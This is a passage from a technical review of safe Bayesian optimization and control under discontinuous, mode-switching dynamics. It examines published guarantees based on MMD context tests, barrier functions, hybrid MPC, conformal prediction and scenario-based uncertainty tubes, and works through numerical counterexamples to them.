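where r is the number of samples and the kernel has a maximum of 1. For r = 2,500 and δ = 0.05, η is 0.42. They calculate that 2,500 samples were enough to distinguish the heavier contexts, but that telling "no weight" from "weight 1" with a guarantee would have taken about 350,000. At the 200 samples per second of their simulations, this is a run of 29 minutes.

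The requirement may be even harder to meet, because consecutive states are correlated and the theorem assumes nearly independent samples. In the experiment, the algorithm used only every 50th sample. If r counts only these, 2,500 recorded samples give r = 50, and η is about 3. MMD² cannot exceed 2 with this kernel, so the guarantee would not apply to any pair of contexts. The test still identified the context correctly every time in the experiment.

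These test runs take time and wear out the machine, so the algorithm also learns to recognize contexts from the pictures. For each context c and picture y, it estimates the probability p_c(y) from the labelled pictures so far and computes an interval around the estimate. The interval accounts for the limited data, for possible mistakes in the labels, and for each picture coming with a label rather than a probability. It applies to the particular picture, unlike the average misclassification rates from earlier theory. The algorithm skips the test run only if the lower end of the interval exceeds a threshold p_safe.

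One term in the published formula needs correction. It multiplies the prediction for labels that all equal 1 by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of a wrong identification. This product is close to 1 near the data, which would make every interval useless. The factor is probably a slip, because wrong labels should contribute in proportion to δ.

The intervals also require a bound on the RKHS norm of p_c. The smoothness assumption thus applies to the classifier instead of the dynamics, and it is plausible as long as the measurement leaves some doubt about the context. If a tiny change in the measurement switches the context with certainty, p_c jumps from 0 to 1, and the assumption fails as it did for GP classifiers of crash constraints.

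Once the algorithm has settled on a context, SafeOpt chooses the next controller from the data for that context. Baumann and Schön prove that an experiment is safe with probability at least

(1 − δ_safe) · p_safe · (1 − δ_class) · (1 − δ_MMD).

The other three factors cover SafeOpt's own failure probability, the classification intervals and the context test. Doubt about the mode enters the product directly through p_safe. With p_safe = 0.8, as in the simulations, and 0.05 for each δ, the product is 0.69, so the theorem would still hold if almost a third of the experiments failed.

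The observed results were much better. On the real pendulum, with either of two weights attached or none, the rod never dropped while SafeOpt tuned one gain. After 312 pictures, the classifier reached more than 70 per cent confidence for one of the weights. In a simulation of 1,000 iterations, SafeOpt without information about the context had 55 failures. The full algorithm had none. A version that ran the test every time also had none, but it took twice as long as plain SafeOpt. A further simulation used five contexts, some so similar that the measurement noise nearly hid the difference. The classifier then made more mistakes at low values of p_safe and usually required a test run at high ones.

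A test before each run cannot help if the mode changes during the run, as when a car drives from asphalt onto ice. The test also works only if the modes behave differently under the safe controller. For the car on two surfaces, a test at 20 m/s with a constant command of 4,800 N would not reveal which surface the car is on, which is one reason to vary the command, as Baumann and Schön do.

### Barrier functions when the regions are known

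Aali and Liu deal with a mode that changes during the run, and assume that the controller always knows which region it is in. They define safety through a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states. For a car that follows another at distance z, they use h = z − 1.6v. The controller may choose only commands for which the rate of change ḣ satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α increases with h and is zero at h = 0. The car can use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, but at h = 0 the margin may not shrink any further.

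The true rate differs from the one that an approximate model predicts, and the difference jumps where the surface changes. Aali and Liu fit a separate GP to this difference in each region r. With mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, the constraint becomes

ḣ_model + μ_r − β_r σ_r + α(h) ≥ 0.

β_r σ_r is a margin for error within the current mode. The controller takes the region as an input, so it has no mode predictor and no margin for a wrong mode. In the driving example, suppose the car ahead drives at 10 m/s and the controlled car brakes from 20 m/s with 19,800 N. On surface 1, h falls by 0.2 m/s, and on surface 2 by 3.8 m/s. If the controller is given the wrong region, the GP's margin does not cover this difference.

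A controller that does not know which surface the car is on could require the constraint to hold for both surfaces. At h = 0 and 20 m/s, the car has to decelerate at 6.25 m/s². That takes 20,200 N on surface 1 and 35,600 N on surface 2, so the controller has to apply the larger force. On surface 1, that force would decelerate the car at 10.9 m/s², if its brakes and tyres can achieve that.

Aali and Liu take β_r from the bound that Srinivas and colleagues proved for functions with a known norm limit. This bound gives impractically large factors, and Aali and Liu do not say what value they used in their simulation. The theory also requires a controller that changes continuously with the state, but the constraint changes abruptly at the border between regions, so the chosen command may jump there too.

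In the simulation, the approximate model had a mass of 1,050 kg instead of 3,300 kg. The car started at 14 m/s, 140 m behind the other car. It violated the safe distance after about 17 s with the approximate model alone, and after about 15 s with a single GP fitted across both surfaces. With separate GPs, it kept the distance throughout. Aali and Liu attribute the uneven commands under the single GP to poor uncertainty estimates between the switching times. However, the description of the road is inconsistent. The second surface lies between 15 and 25 m from the start, but the car is said to enter it after 6 s, when it should be far beyond.

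The training procedure would be unacceptable on a real road because it does not guarantee safety during learning. Each episode runs until the car reaches an unsafe state or the controller finds no permitted command, and the data then improve the GPs for the next episode. After 999 samples in total, the car completed the run safely. The separate GPs therefore fit the dynamics better.

### Predictive control with a learned map of modes

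A controller that isn't given the locations of icy patches has to learn them. In *Tractable Stochastic Hybrid Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Processes for Repetitive Tasks*, D'Souza, Pant and Fischmeister (2025) let a vehicle map the patches while it repeats the same task. They assume that the engineer has already trained a GP for every surface the vehicle may meet.

After each run, the method checks how well each GP explains the measured motion at every point of the path. It combines this likelihood with the current map's probability for each mode m:

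new probability of m ∝ (likelihood under m)^a · (old probability of m).

The exponent a is larger where the vehicle has less earlier data. Suppose the map gives one of two modes a probability of 0.95, but the latest measurement has a likelihood of 0.05 under this mode and 0.95 under the other. With a = 1, the probability drops to 0.5. With a = 0.5, it drops only to 0.81, so the map adapts more slowly to fresh snow but is less sensitive to a single odd measurement. A neural network learns the updated probabilities and extends them to places where the vehicle has not been.

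For each step of the plan, the controller takes the most probable mode at the corresponding point of a reference path and uses that mode's GP. It keeps the planned state away from the limits by a margin that grows with the GP's predicted variance. The controller uses the probabilities only to choose the mode, so a surface that is dry with 51 per cent probability gets the same margin as one that is dry with 99 per cent probability.

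The constraint should hold with a chosen probability, such as 0.99. If the map is wrong at 5 per cent of the points, the margin cannot ensure this unless the plan also respects the limits under the other mode. D'Souza and colleagues call their approach heuristic and say it lacks the guarantees available for systems with a single mode.

They tested the constraints on a simulated system with two state variables and three modes, and gave the controller the true map. The controller had to follow the edge of the permitted region for 100 steps. Without the margin, it left the region in 32 of the 100 steps on average. With a required probability of 0.99, none of the three versions of the controller left the region in 30 runs. With 0.9, which allows ten violations per run, they left it in an average of between 0.05 and 1.4 steps per run.

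The exact version chooses the mode of every future step together with the commands, and it took 2 seconds to plan 6 steps ahead on a figure-eight course. The approximations take the modes from the reference path in advance, and they planned 30 steps in 25 to 84 milliseconds. According to the tables, their costs were 4 to 17 per cent higher than the exact version's, although the abstract describes a difference of about this size as an improvement.

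D'Souza and colleagues used the learned map only in a separate simulation, in which a quadrotor repeatedly flew a figure eight. After the third run, the modes changed in parts of the space. The cost rose in the fourth run, while the map was out of date, and fell again as the map adapted. A controller that assumed the current mode would last for the whole plan had a similarly accurate map but higher costs, because it could not anticipate a switch. The paper reports costs and map accuracy for this test, but not how often the quadrotor violated constraints. All the violation counts come from runs with a correct map, so they don't measure how often the vehicle would leave its limits when the map is wrong, as in the fourth run.

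## Bounds that rest on sampling instead of smoothness, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several groups have derived bounds for control from random samples, instead of relying on known switching modes or a limit on how fast the function can change. One approach, conformal prediction, uses the size of a model's past errors to bound its next one. Another draws many complete functions from a random model and uses their range as the uncertainty tube. Neither needs a Lipschitz constant or a norm limit, so both apply to functions with jumps. However, the samples must resemble the machine's actual behavior, and the stated probability is an average over all cases, so the bounds can fail more often near a jump.

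### Calibrating an interval on past errors

Conformal prediction needs a finished model f̂ and n measurements that the engineer did not use to fit it. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, describe the most common version. For each of these measurements, the engineer computes a score, such as the absolute error |y − f̂(x)|. She sorts the scores from small to large and picks the one at position

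k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the share of errors she accepts and the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is q̂, the interval from f̂(x) − q̂ to f̂(x) + q̂ contains the measurement at a new input x with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores and assumes that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, and in 90 of them it is no larger than q̂. This argument does not depend on the shape of the function. A poor model has larger scores and therefore wider intervals, but the same coverage.

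The 90 per cent coverage is an average over both new cases and calibration sets. For any one set of 99 measurements, the coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about three percentage points.

### Missing every case near a jump

Suppose a model of the step example has an error of at most 0.1 in 95 per cent of cases. In the other 5 per cent, the input lies so close to the edge that the model predicts the wrong level, with an error of 2. About five of 99 calibration cases then have a score of 2. The ninetieth-smallest score is still at most 0.1 unless ten or more calibration cases lie that close to the edge, which has a probability below 3 per cent.

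The resulting interval misses every case near the edge. It covers about 95 per cent of the remaining cases, so its total coverage is about 90 per cent, the guaranteed level.

If 15 per cent of the cases lie near the edge, the ninetieth score will usually be 2. Because q̂ is the same for all inputs, the interval then extends 2 to either side of every prediction. At a safe parameter far from the edge, it runs from about −1 to 3, and an algorithm that relies on the lower end cannot approve even this parameter. Choosing α below the share of cases near the edge has the same effect, and the engineer would need to know that share to choose α.

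The engineer can let the interval's width vary by dividing each error by a local estimate of uncertainty before sorting the scores. This widens the interval near the jump only if the estimate is large there. A jump GP that slightly misplaces the edge has a small standard deviation on both sides, so dividing by it would not help.

### Intervals for whole runs

Ma and colleagues use conformal prediction to check whether a controller keeps a system safe. They train a neural network to predict the next state and calibrate an interval for its errors. Reachability analysis then computes all the states the system could reach if each prediction error fell anywhere within the interval. The controller passes if all these states are safe up to a chosen number of steps. A further bound accounts for the unknown distribution of starting states. Most earlier work that combined conformal prediction with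 reachability analysis required smooth dynamics, but this method does not.

The steps of one run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. One remedy is to calibrate each step separately and add up the risks. For a total risk of 10 per cent over 20 steps, each step may then have a risk of only 0.5 per cent, which requires at least 199 calibration runs and gives wide intervals. Ma and colleagues instead adopt a method that assigns one score to the whole run:

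s = max(w₁s₁, w₂s₂, …, w_T s_T),

where sₜ is the error at step t and an optimizer chooses the weights to make the intervals tight. Now only the runs have to be exchangeable, and nine calibration runs are enough to define a 90 per cent interval.

Scoring whole runs instead of single steps also affects how the intervals handle jumps. Suppose each run has 20 steps and the robot's foot lands during exactly one of them. Landings make up 5 per cent of all steps, so a 90 per cent interval calibrated on single steps can miss all of them. If the score is instead the largest error in a run, it takes the landing error into account, and the intervals have to contain that error in at least 90 per cent of runs. But if the landing can happen at any step, the intervals have to be about as wide as the jump at every step, and the reachable set may become too large for a safety proof.

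Ma and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks involving a cart with a pole, lane following, drones and navigation. They report that it gave the strongest provable guarantees of the methods they compared, and that it earned high rewards. These tasks have few or no impacts, so they do not show how wide the intervals become when a foot lands. Exchangeability also no longer holds once the controller changes, so an engineer who retrains it has to calibrate again.

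### A failure rate instead of a safety certificate

In safe BO, the algorithm chooses each experiment on the basis of earlier results, so the experiments are never exchangeable. Zhang, Park and Simeone address this problem in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023). Online conformal prediction corrects the safety margin after each result. In its basic form, the margin θ follows the rule

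θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η (eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 after a violation and 0 after a safe run, and η sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.1, one violation widens the margin by 0.9η and each safe run narrows it by 0.1η, so nine safe runs cancel one violation. Adding up the corrections over T experiments gives the share of violations:

(e₁ + … + e_T) / T = α + (θ_T₊₁ − θ₁) / (ηT).

The margin stops growing once it is so wide that the algorithm can choose only parameters already known to be safe, because no further violations then occur. The last term therefore has an upper limit that shrinks as T grows, so the long-run share of violations is at most α.

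This calculation uses no property of the constraint function, so it also covers the step example. The algorithm would approach the edge, fail, retreat and eventually return. Zhang, Park and Simeone explicitly accept such failures. The user can choose the violation rate, but it cannot be zero. A rate of 10 per cent means two failures in 20 experiments. That may be acceptable for a process that an operator can restart in a minute, but not for a robot that may break the first time it falls.

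### Scenarios for the noise

In December 2025, Tokmak and colleagues combined SafeOpt with the scenario approach, an optimization method that replaces a condition on an unknown random quantity with the same condition on random samples of it. They sampled only the measurement noise. The engineer specifies a noise distribution, the computer draws m values from it, and the largest absolute value becomes the bound on the real noise.

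The violation level ν limits the chance that the real noise exceeds this bound, and κ limits the chance that the computer draws an unlucky set of samples, for which the first limit does not hold. A set is unlucky if all m draws miss the most extreme share ν of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − ν)^m. For ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the computer needs 66 draws. To cover all experiments, the team replaces κ with the values κₜ = 6κ/(π²t²) at experiment t, which add up to κ over all experiments. The number of draws grows slowly, from 71 at the first experiment to 128 at the twentieth.

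In a January 2026 talk, *Bayesian optimization and scenario programming for safe control parameter tuning*, Tokmak points out that conformal prediction with a separate calibration set gives exactly the same guarantee for this noise bound. The two approaches differ mainly when the engineer wants to bound more than one number.

The sampled bound allows noise that the usual theory excludes. In one simulation with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the parameter, standard safe Bayesian optimization violated the safety limit, while the new algorithm explored more cautiously and did not. The new algorithm also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm over 200 iterations without a violation.

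The proof has a gap. The tube at experiment t depends on all t noise values, and each may exceed its bound with probability ν. The proof goes from bounding each value to bounding all of them without adding up these probabilities. The error is probably small in practice, since the largest of 71 or more draws is usually far above a typical noise value. The method still excludes jumps, because it requires a continuous kernel and a known RKHS norm.

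In the talk, Tokmak asked whether one could drop this requirement and assume only that the unknown function and the sampled functions come from the same random source.

### Scenarios for the whole function

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues carried out this idea in April 2026 and called it function-based uncertainty quantification. They write the unknown function as a weighted sum of basis functions that the user selects:

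h(a) = c₁φ₁(a) + c₂φ₂(a) + … + c_Rφ_R(a).

The user also chooses a probability distribution for the coefficients. Each random draw of the coefficients defines a complete function, which has jumps if the basis functions do.

A raw draw ignores the experiments carried out so far. To take them into account, the computer also draws a noise value for each measurement and then changes the coefficients as little as possible, so that the function passes through the measurements minus the drawn noise. If c_P is the vector of drawn coefficients, this minimum-norm fit is

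c = c_P + Φ⁺ (y − ε − Φ c_P).

Φ contains the values of the basis functions at the tested parameters, y contains the measurements, and ε is the drawn noise. Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ and gives the smallest change that closes the gap. The result is one scenario. At the tested parameters, scenarios differ only by the noise, but elsewhere they may differ widely.

The lower end of the tube at each parameter is the smallest value among the m scenarios, and the upper end is the largest:

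ℓ(a) = minⱼ ρⱼ(a) and u(a) = maxⱼ ρⱼ(a).

The computer evaluates this tube on a grid of N parameters. Unlike the tube μ ± βσ, it needs no factor β and does not have to be symmetric around a mean. If some scenarios drop at a parameter and others do not, this tube contains both levels there.

### How many scenarios the tube needs

If the unknown function comes from the same distribution as the m scenarios, it is one of m + 1 interchangeable functions. It can leave the tube only if it is the highest or lowest of them at some grid point. With N grid points, there are at most 2N such functions, so the probability of leaving the tube is on average at most 2N/(m + 1).

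The team's first theorem turns this into a statement with high confidence. If there are I unknown functions, the tube has d = 2NI free numbers, and the theorem requires

Σₛ₌₀^(d−1) C(m, s) νˢ (1 − ν)^(m−s) ≤ κₜ,

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s items out of m. With confidence 1 − κₜ, the functions then lie inside the tube at all grid points at once with probability at least 1 − ν.

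For one function, 1,000 grid points, ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the first iteration requires 21,403 scenarios. A finer grid requires more scenarios, even though neighbouring grid points often have nearly the same value. The pendulum task has three functions on 10,201 grid points and would require about 620,000 scenarios.

Using many scenarios also makes the tube wider than necessary, because the extremes of 21,403 functions lie further apart than those of a few hundred. In the team's example, the scenarios were sums of cosine waves, and only 40 of the 21,403 touched the edge of the tube. The team calls these the support scenarios, since removing any other scenario would not change the tube. If 40 is typical, the probability that a new function goes outside the tube is about 40/21,404, or 0.2 per cent, although the user was willing to accept 10 per cent.

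The second theorem therefore uses the number of support scenarios that the computer actually finds, a technique known as wait-and-judge. The algorithm draws m scenarios, builds the tube and counts the s scenarios that touch it. It then solves

(κₜ/(m + 1)) Σᵣ₌ₛ^m C(r, s) τ^(r−s) = C(m, s) τ^(m−s)

for τ. The probability that the unknown function leaves the tube is at most 1 − τ, with confidence 1 − κₜ. If 1 − τ is still above ν, the algorithm uses the observed s to choose a larger m and draws again. With the settings above, the first batch has about 120 scenarios. In the cosine example, the algorithm stopped at 596 scenarios, of which 31 touched the tube, and the tube was visibly tighter than with 21,403.

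The underlying theorem applies to a batch whose size is fixed in advance, but the algorithm tries several sizes and stops at the first one that passes. Each round adds another chance of an unlucky batch. This has little effect here because κₜ is so small that the confidence is still 99.7 per cent after five rounds at the first iteration.

The step example shows that such a tube can allow for a jump and still let the safe set grow. Suppose each scenario equals 1 up to a random edge, uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 1, and −1 from there on. Only two scenarios touch the tube, those with the leftmost and rightmost edges, so wait-and-judge needs about 142 scenarios. The leftmost of 142 edges lies on average at about 0.106, so the safe set grows from 0.1 to about that point. A risk of 10 per cent would permit growth to 0.19, but the method gives up most of that growth to guard against an unlucky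 batch of scenarios.

### Tests on a pendulum and with a discontinuous basis

The team uses these tubes in an algorithm similar to SafeOpt. Their algorithm approves parameters by their lower bounds alone and replaces SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule for finding expanders with a geometric one. Under this rule, a safe parameter is an expander if it is the closest safe parameter to some point outside the safe set.

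In the first test, the unknown function was the sum of cosine waves from the example above, with a safety threshold that made 20 per cent of the range unsafe. Starting from one safe parameter, the algorithm found the global maximum within 30 experiments and never tried an unsafe parameter. The model was correct by construction, so this test checks the algorithm but not the assumption about the machine.

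The second test was the tuning task on the real Furuta pendulum. The algorithm ran for 20 iterations without violating an angle limit, and the best controller it found let the rod swing much less than the initial one did. Even if the runs were independent, 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 14 per cent per run.

In the pendulum experiment, the basis functions were bumps given by a Matérn kernel, which is continuous. Every scenario was therefore continuous, so the experiment provides no evidence about jumps. The bumps were also narrow, with a length scale of one grid step. A bump falls to 48 per cent of its height after one step and to 3 per cent after three, so each measurement gives information only about nearby points. This makes the search cautious, which may explain the absence of violations better than the theorem does.

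Jumps appear only in the third test, where the team used Haar wavelets, which take one value on the left half of an interval and the opposite value on the right half. The coefficients came from a Student's t distribution, which produces large values more often than a normal distribution. The team computed the tube after one measurement at a = 0.1, and again after fifteen evenly spaced measurements between 0 and 0.01. In both cases the tube contained the unknown function and narrowed around the measurements.

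This shows that the method can produce a tube around a discontinuous function drawn from the assumed model. The team did not run safe BO with this basis, so no experiment shows the algorithm approaching an unknown jump in a constraint and stopping in time.

### When the scenarios follow the wrong distribution

The theorems assume that the scenarios follow the posterior, which is the distribution of the unknown function given the data. The minimum-norm fit produces the posterior if the coefficients are independent and normal with equal variances and the measurements have no noise, but not in general.

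Noise alone makes the scenarios differ from the posterior. Suppose the function's value at some parameter has prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and the measurement is 3. A measurement this high is probably partly due to noise, so the posterior has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The scenarios pass through the measurement minus a random noise value, so they have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Two standard deviations below the mean is 0.1 for the posterior and 1 for the scenarios. The difference is small when the noise is small, as it probably was on the pendulum.

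With jumps, the difference can be larger. Suppose the step scenarios are now on a grid with spacing 0.01, and noise-free runs at 0.1 and 0.5 both return 1. The edge then lies above 0.5, so the posterior consists only of the drawn functions with an edge above 0.5. The minimum-norm fit also keeps the other draws, but changes them to match the data. If the basis consists of a constant and one step at each grid point, the correction to a draw with its edge at 0.3 has to rise by 2 between 0.1 and 0.5. The smallest correction spreads this rise over 40 steps of 0.05. The corrected function climbs to 1.95, drops to 0 at 0.3 and climbs back to 1 at 0.5, which no function in the user's model does.

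The repaired functions, which make up 44 per cent of all scenarios, also stay at 1 everywhere beyond 0.5, so none of them has an edge in the region where the search goes next. As a result, only 11 per cent of the scenarios have an edge above 0.5 and up to 0.6, while the posterior probability of such an edge is 20 per cent. A tube with a stated risk of 10 per cent may then have a real risk of 18 per cent.

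In this example, the engineer could discard all scenarios that contradict the data instead of repairing those scenarios. This gives the correct posterior but becomes slow as measurements accumulate, because the computer has to discard more scenarios. With continuous coefficients and exact measurements, it would have to discard all of them.

The model may also be wrong. If a user selects cosine waves and the machine has a jump, the theorem no longer applies. The team lists robustness to a wrong model as future work. Tokmak stressed in his talk that even with a correct model, the guarantee is only marginal.

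### Twenty experiments at ten per cent each

The safety theorem covers each iteration separately. The team set ν to 0.1 in the experiments, so at any one iteration the next experiment is safe with probability at least 90 per cent. The risk over a whole search could exceed 10 per cent.

The risks of 20 iterations add up to 20 × 0.1 = 2, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping the total to 0.1 limits each iteration to a risk of 0.005. At this level, the first theorem needs about 430,000 scenarios instead of 21,403 for one function on 1,000 grid points. Wait-and-judge would need about 12,000 if the number of support scenarios stayed at 31, but that number would probably grow. The tube would also get wider, so the search would expand more slowly.

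The theorem does not cover even this addition, because the scenarios' distribution changes with every new measurement and the 20 risks therefore refer to 20 different distributions. The team acknowledges this and describes its tightening of κₜ from one iteration to the next as a heuristic. Making κₜ smaller also addresses only the chance of an unlucky batch and does not reduce the 10 per cent risk that remains with a good one.

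If the scenarios followed the exact posterior at every iteration, the risks could be added across iterations. Each posterior would describe the same random function given more data, and each risk, averaged over all possible data, would stay below its limit. The mismatch between the minimum-norm fit and the posterior is therefore also an obstacle to a guarantee for the whole search.

The observed failure rate may still be far below these limits. A function can leave the tube without causing a failure if it does so at a parameter the algorithm never tries, or if it exceeds the upper bound, which does not affect safety. The 20 successful pendulum runs are consistent with a failure rate far below the limits, but are too few to measure the gap.

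### What one measurement reveals under a Haar basis

A tube that allows jumps is useful for exploration only if a safe measurement makes neighbouring parameters more likely to be safe. That depends on the sizes of the coefficients, and the calculation is short for Haar wavelets.

The basis on the range from 0 to 1 contains one constant function and wavelets at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. Level j divides the range into 2ʲ intervals, each with its own wavelet. In the orthonormal version, each wavelet equals +2^(j/2) on the left half of its interval, −2^(j/2) on the right half and 0 elsewhere. Ten levels divide the range into 1,024 cells, and the function is constant on each.

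Let all coefficients be independent with mean 0 and variance v, and take two parameters in different cells. At the coarse levels, both lie in the same half of the same interval. At some level p they lie in opposite halves of one interval, and at finer levels they share no interval. Each level below p contributes +2ʲ to the covariance of the two function values, level p contributes −2^p, and the constant contributes 1:

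v · [1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(p−1)) − 2^p] = v · [1 + (2^p − 1) − 2^p] = 0.

The values at the two parameters are uncorrelated, however close the parameters are. The minimum-norm fit then changes a scenario only in the cells that contain measurements. In every other cell, the tube stays as wide as it was before the first experiment, and the safe set cannot grow. The same happens with the kernel that equals 1 for identical parameters and 0 for all others, even though the coarse-level wavelets cover large parts of the range.

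Data are informative about neighbouring parameters only if the coefficients shrink at finer levels. The table compares three choices for ten levels. The coefficients are normally distributed, the function values have a standard deviation of 1, and a noise-free run at a = 0.59 has returned 1. The lower bound is two standard deviations below the mean.

| Variance of the coefficients from one level to the next finer one | Correlation between 0.59 and 0.61 | Lower bound at 0.61 |
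|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0 | −2.00 |
| Halves | 0.36 | −1.50 |
| Falls to a quarter | 0.94 | 0.25 |

Only the last choice lets the algorithm accept a = 0.61, which is an error in the step example because the true value there is −1. Under this model, the true value is 5.6 standard deviations below the predicted value, so hardly any scenario would contain such a drop. The second choice makes the drop plausible, so the algorithm correctly stops.

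In all three rows, the values at 0.499 and 0.501 are uncorrelated because the midpoint of the range separates them at level 0. A safe run at 0.499 therefore gives no information about 0.501, even under the model in which a run at 0.59 leaves little uncertainty about 0.61. This asymmetry comes from where the wavelets divide the range, not from the machine. A larger variance for the constant function would reduce it.

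The row that applies to the team's Haar test depends on the height of the wavelets. If the variances are equal, the first row applies to orthonormal wavelets and the second to wavelets that all have height 1. The paper does not state the height, but it refers to a textbook by Mallat that uses the orthonormal version.

The reported result also fits orthonormal wavelets better than wavelets of height 1. With ten levels, the team's coefficients give function values a standard deviation of about 0.36 for orthonormal wavelets and 0.04 for wavelets of height 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, if the stated 0.01 is a variance. With wavelets of height 1, passing the scenarios through such noisy measurements would have widened the tube at the tested parameters, but the team reports that the tube narrowed.

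If the wavelets were orthonormal, the fifteen measurements between 0 and 0.01 were less than one cell apart. Every cell in that range then contained at least one measurement, so the tube could narrow throughout without information passing between cells. A test with measurements several cells apart would show whether the model can certify an untried parameter.
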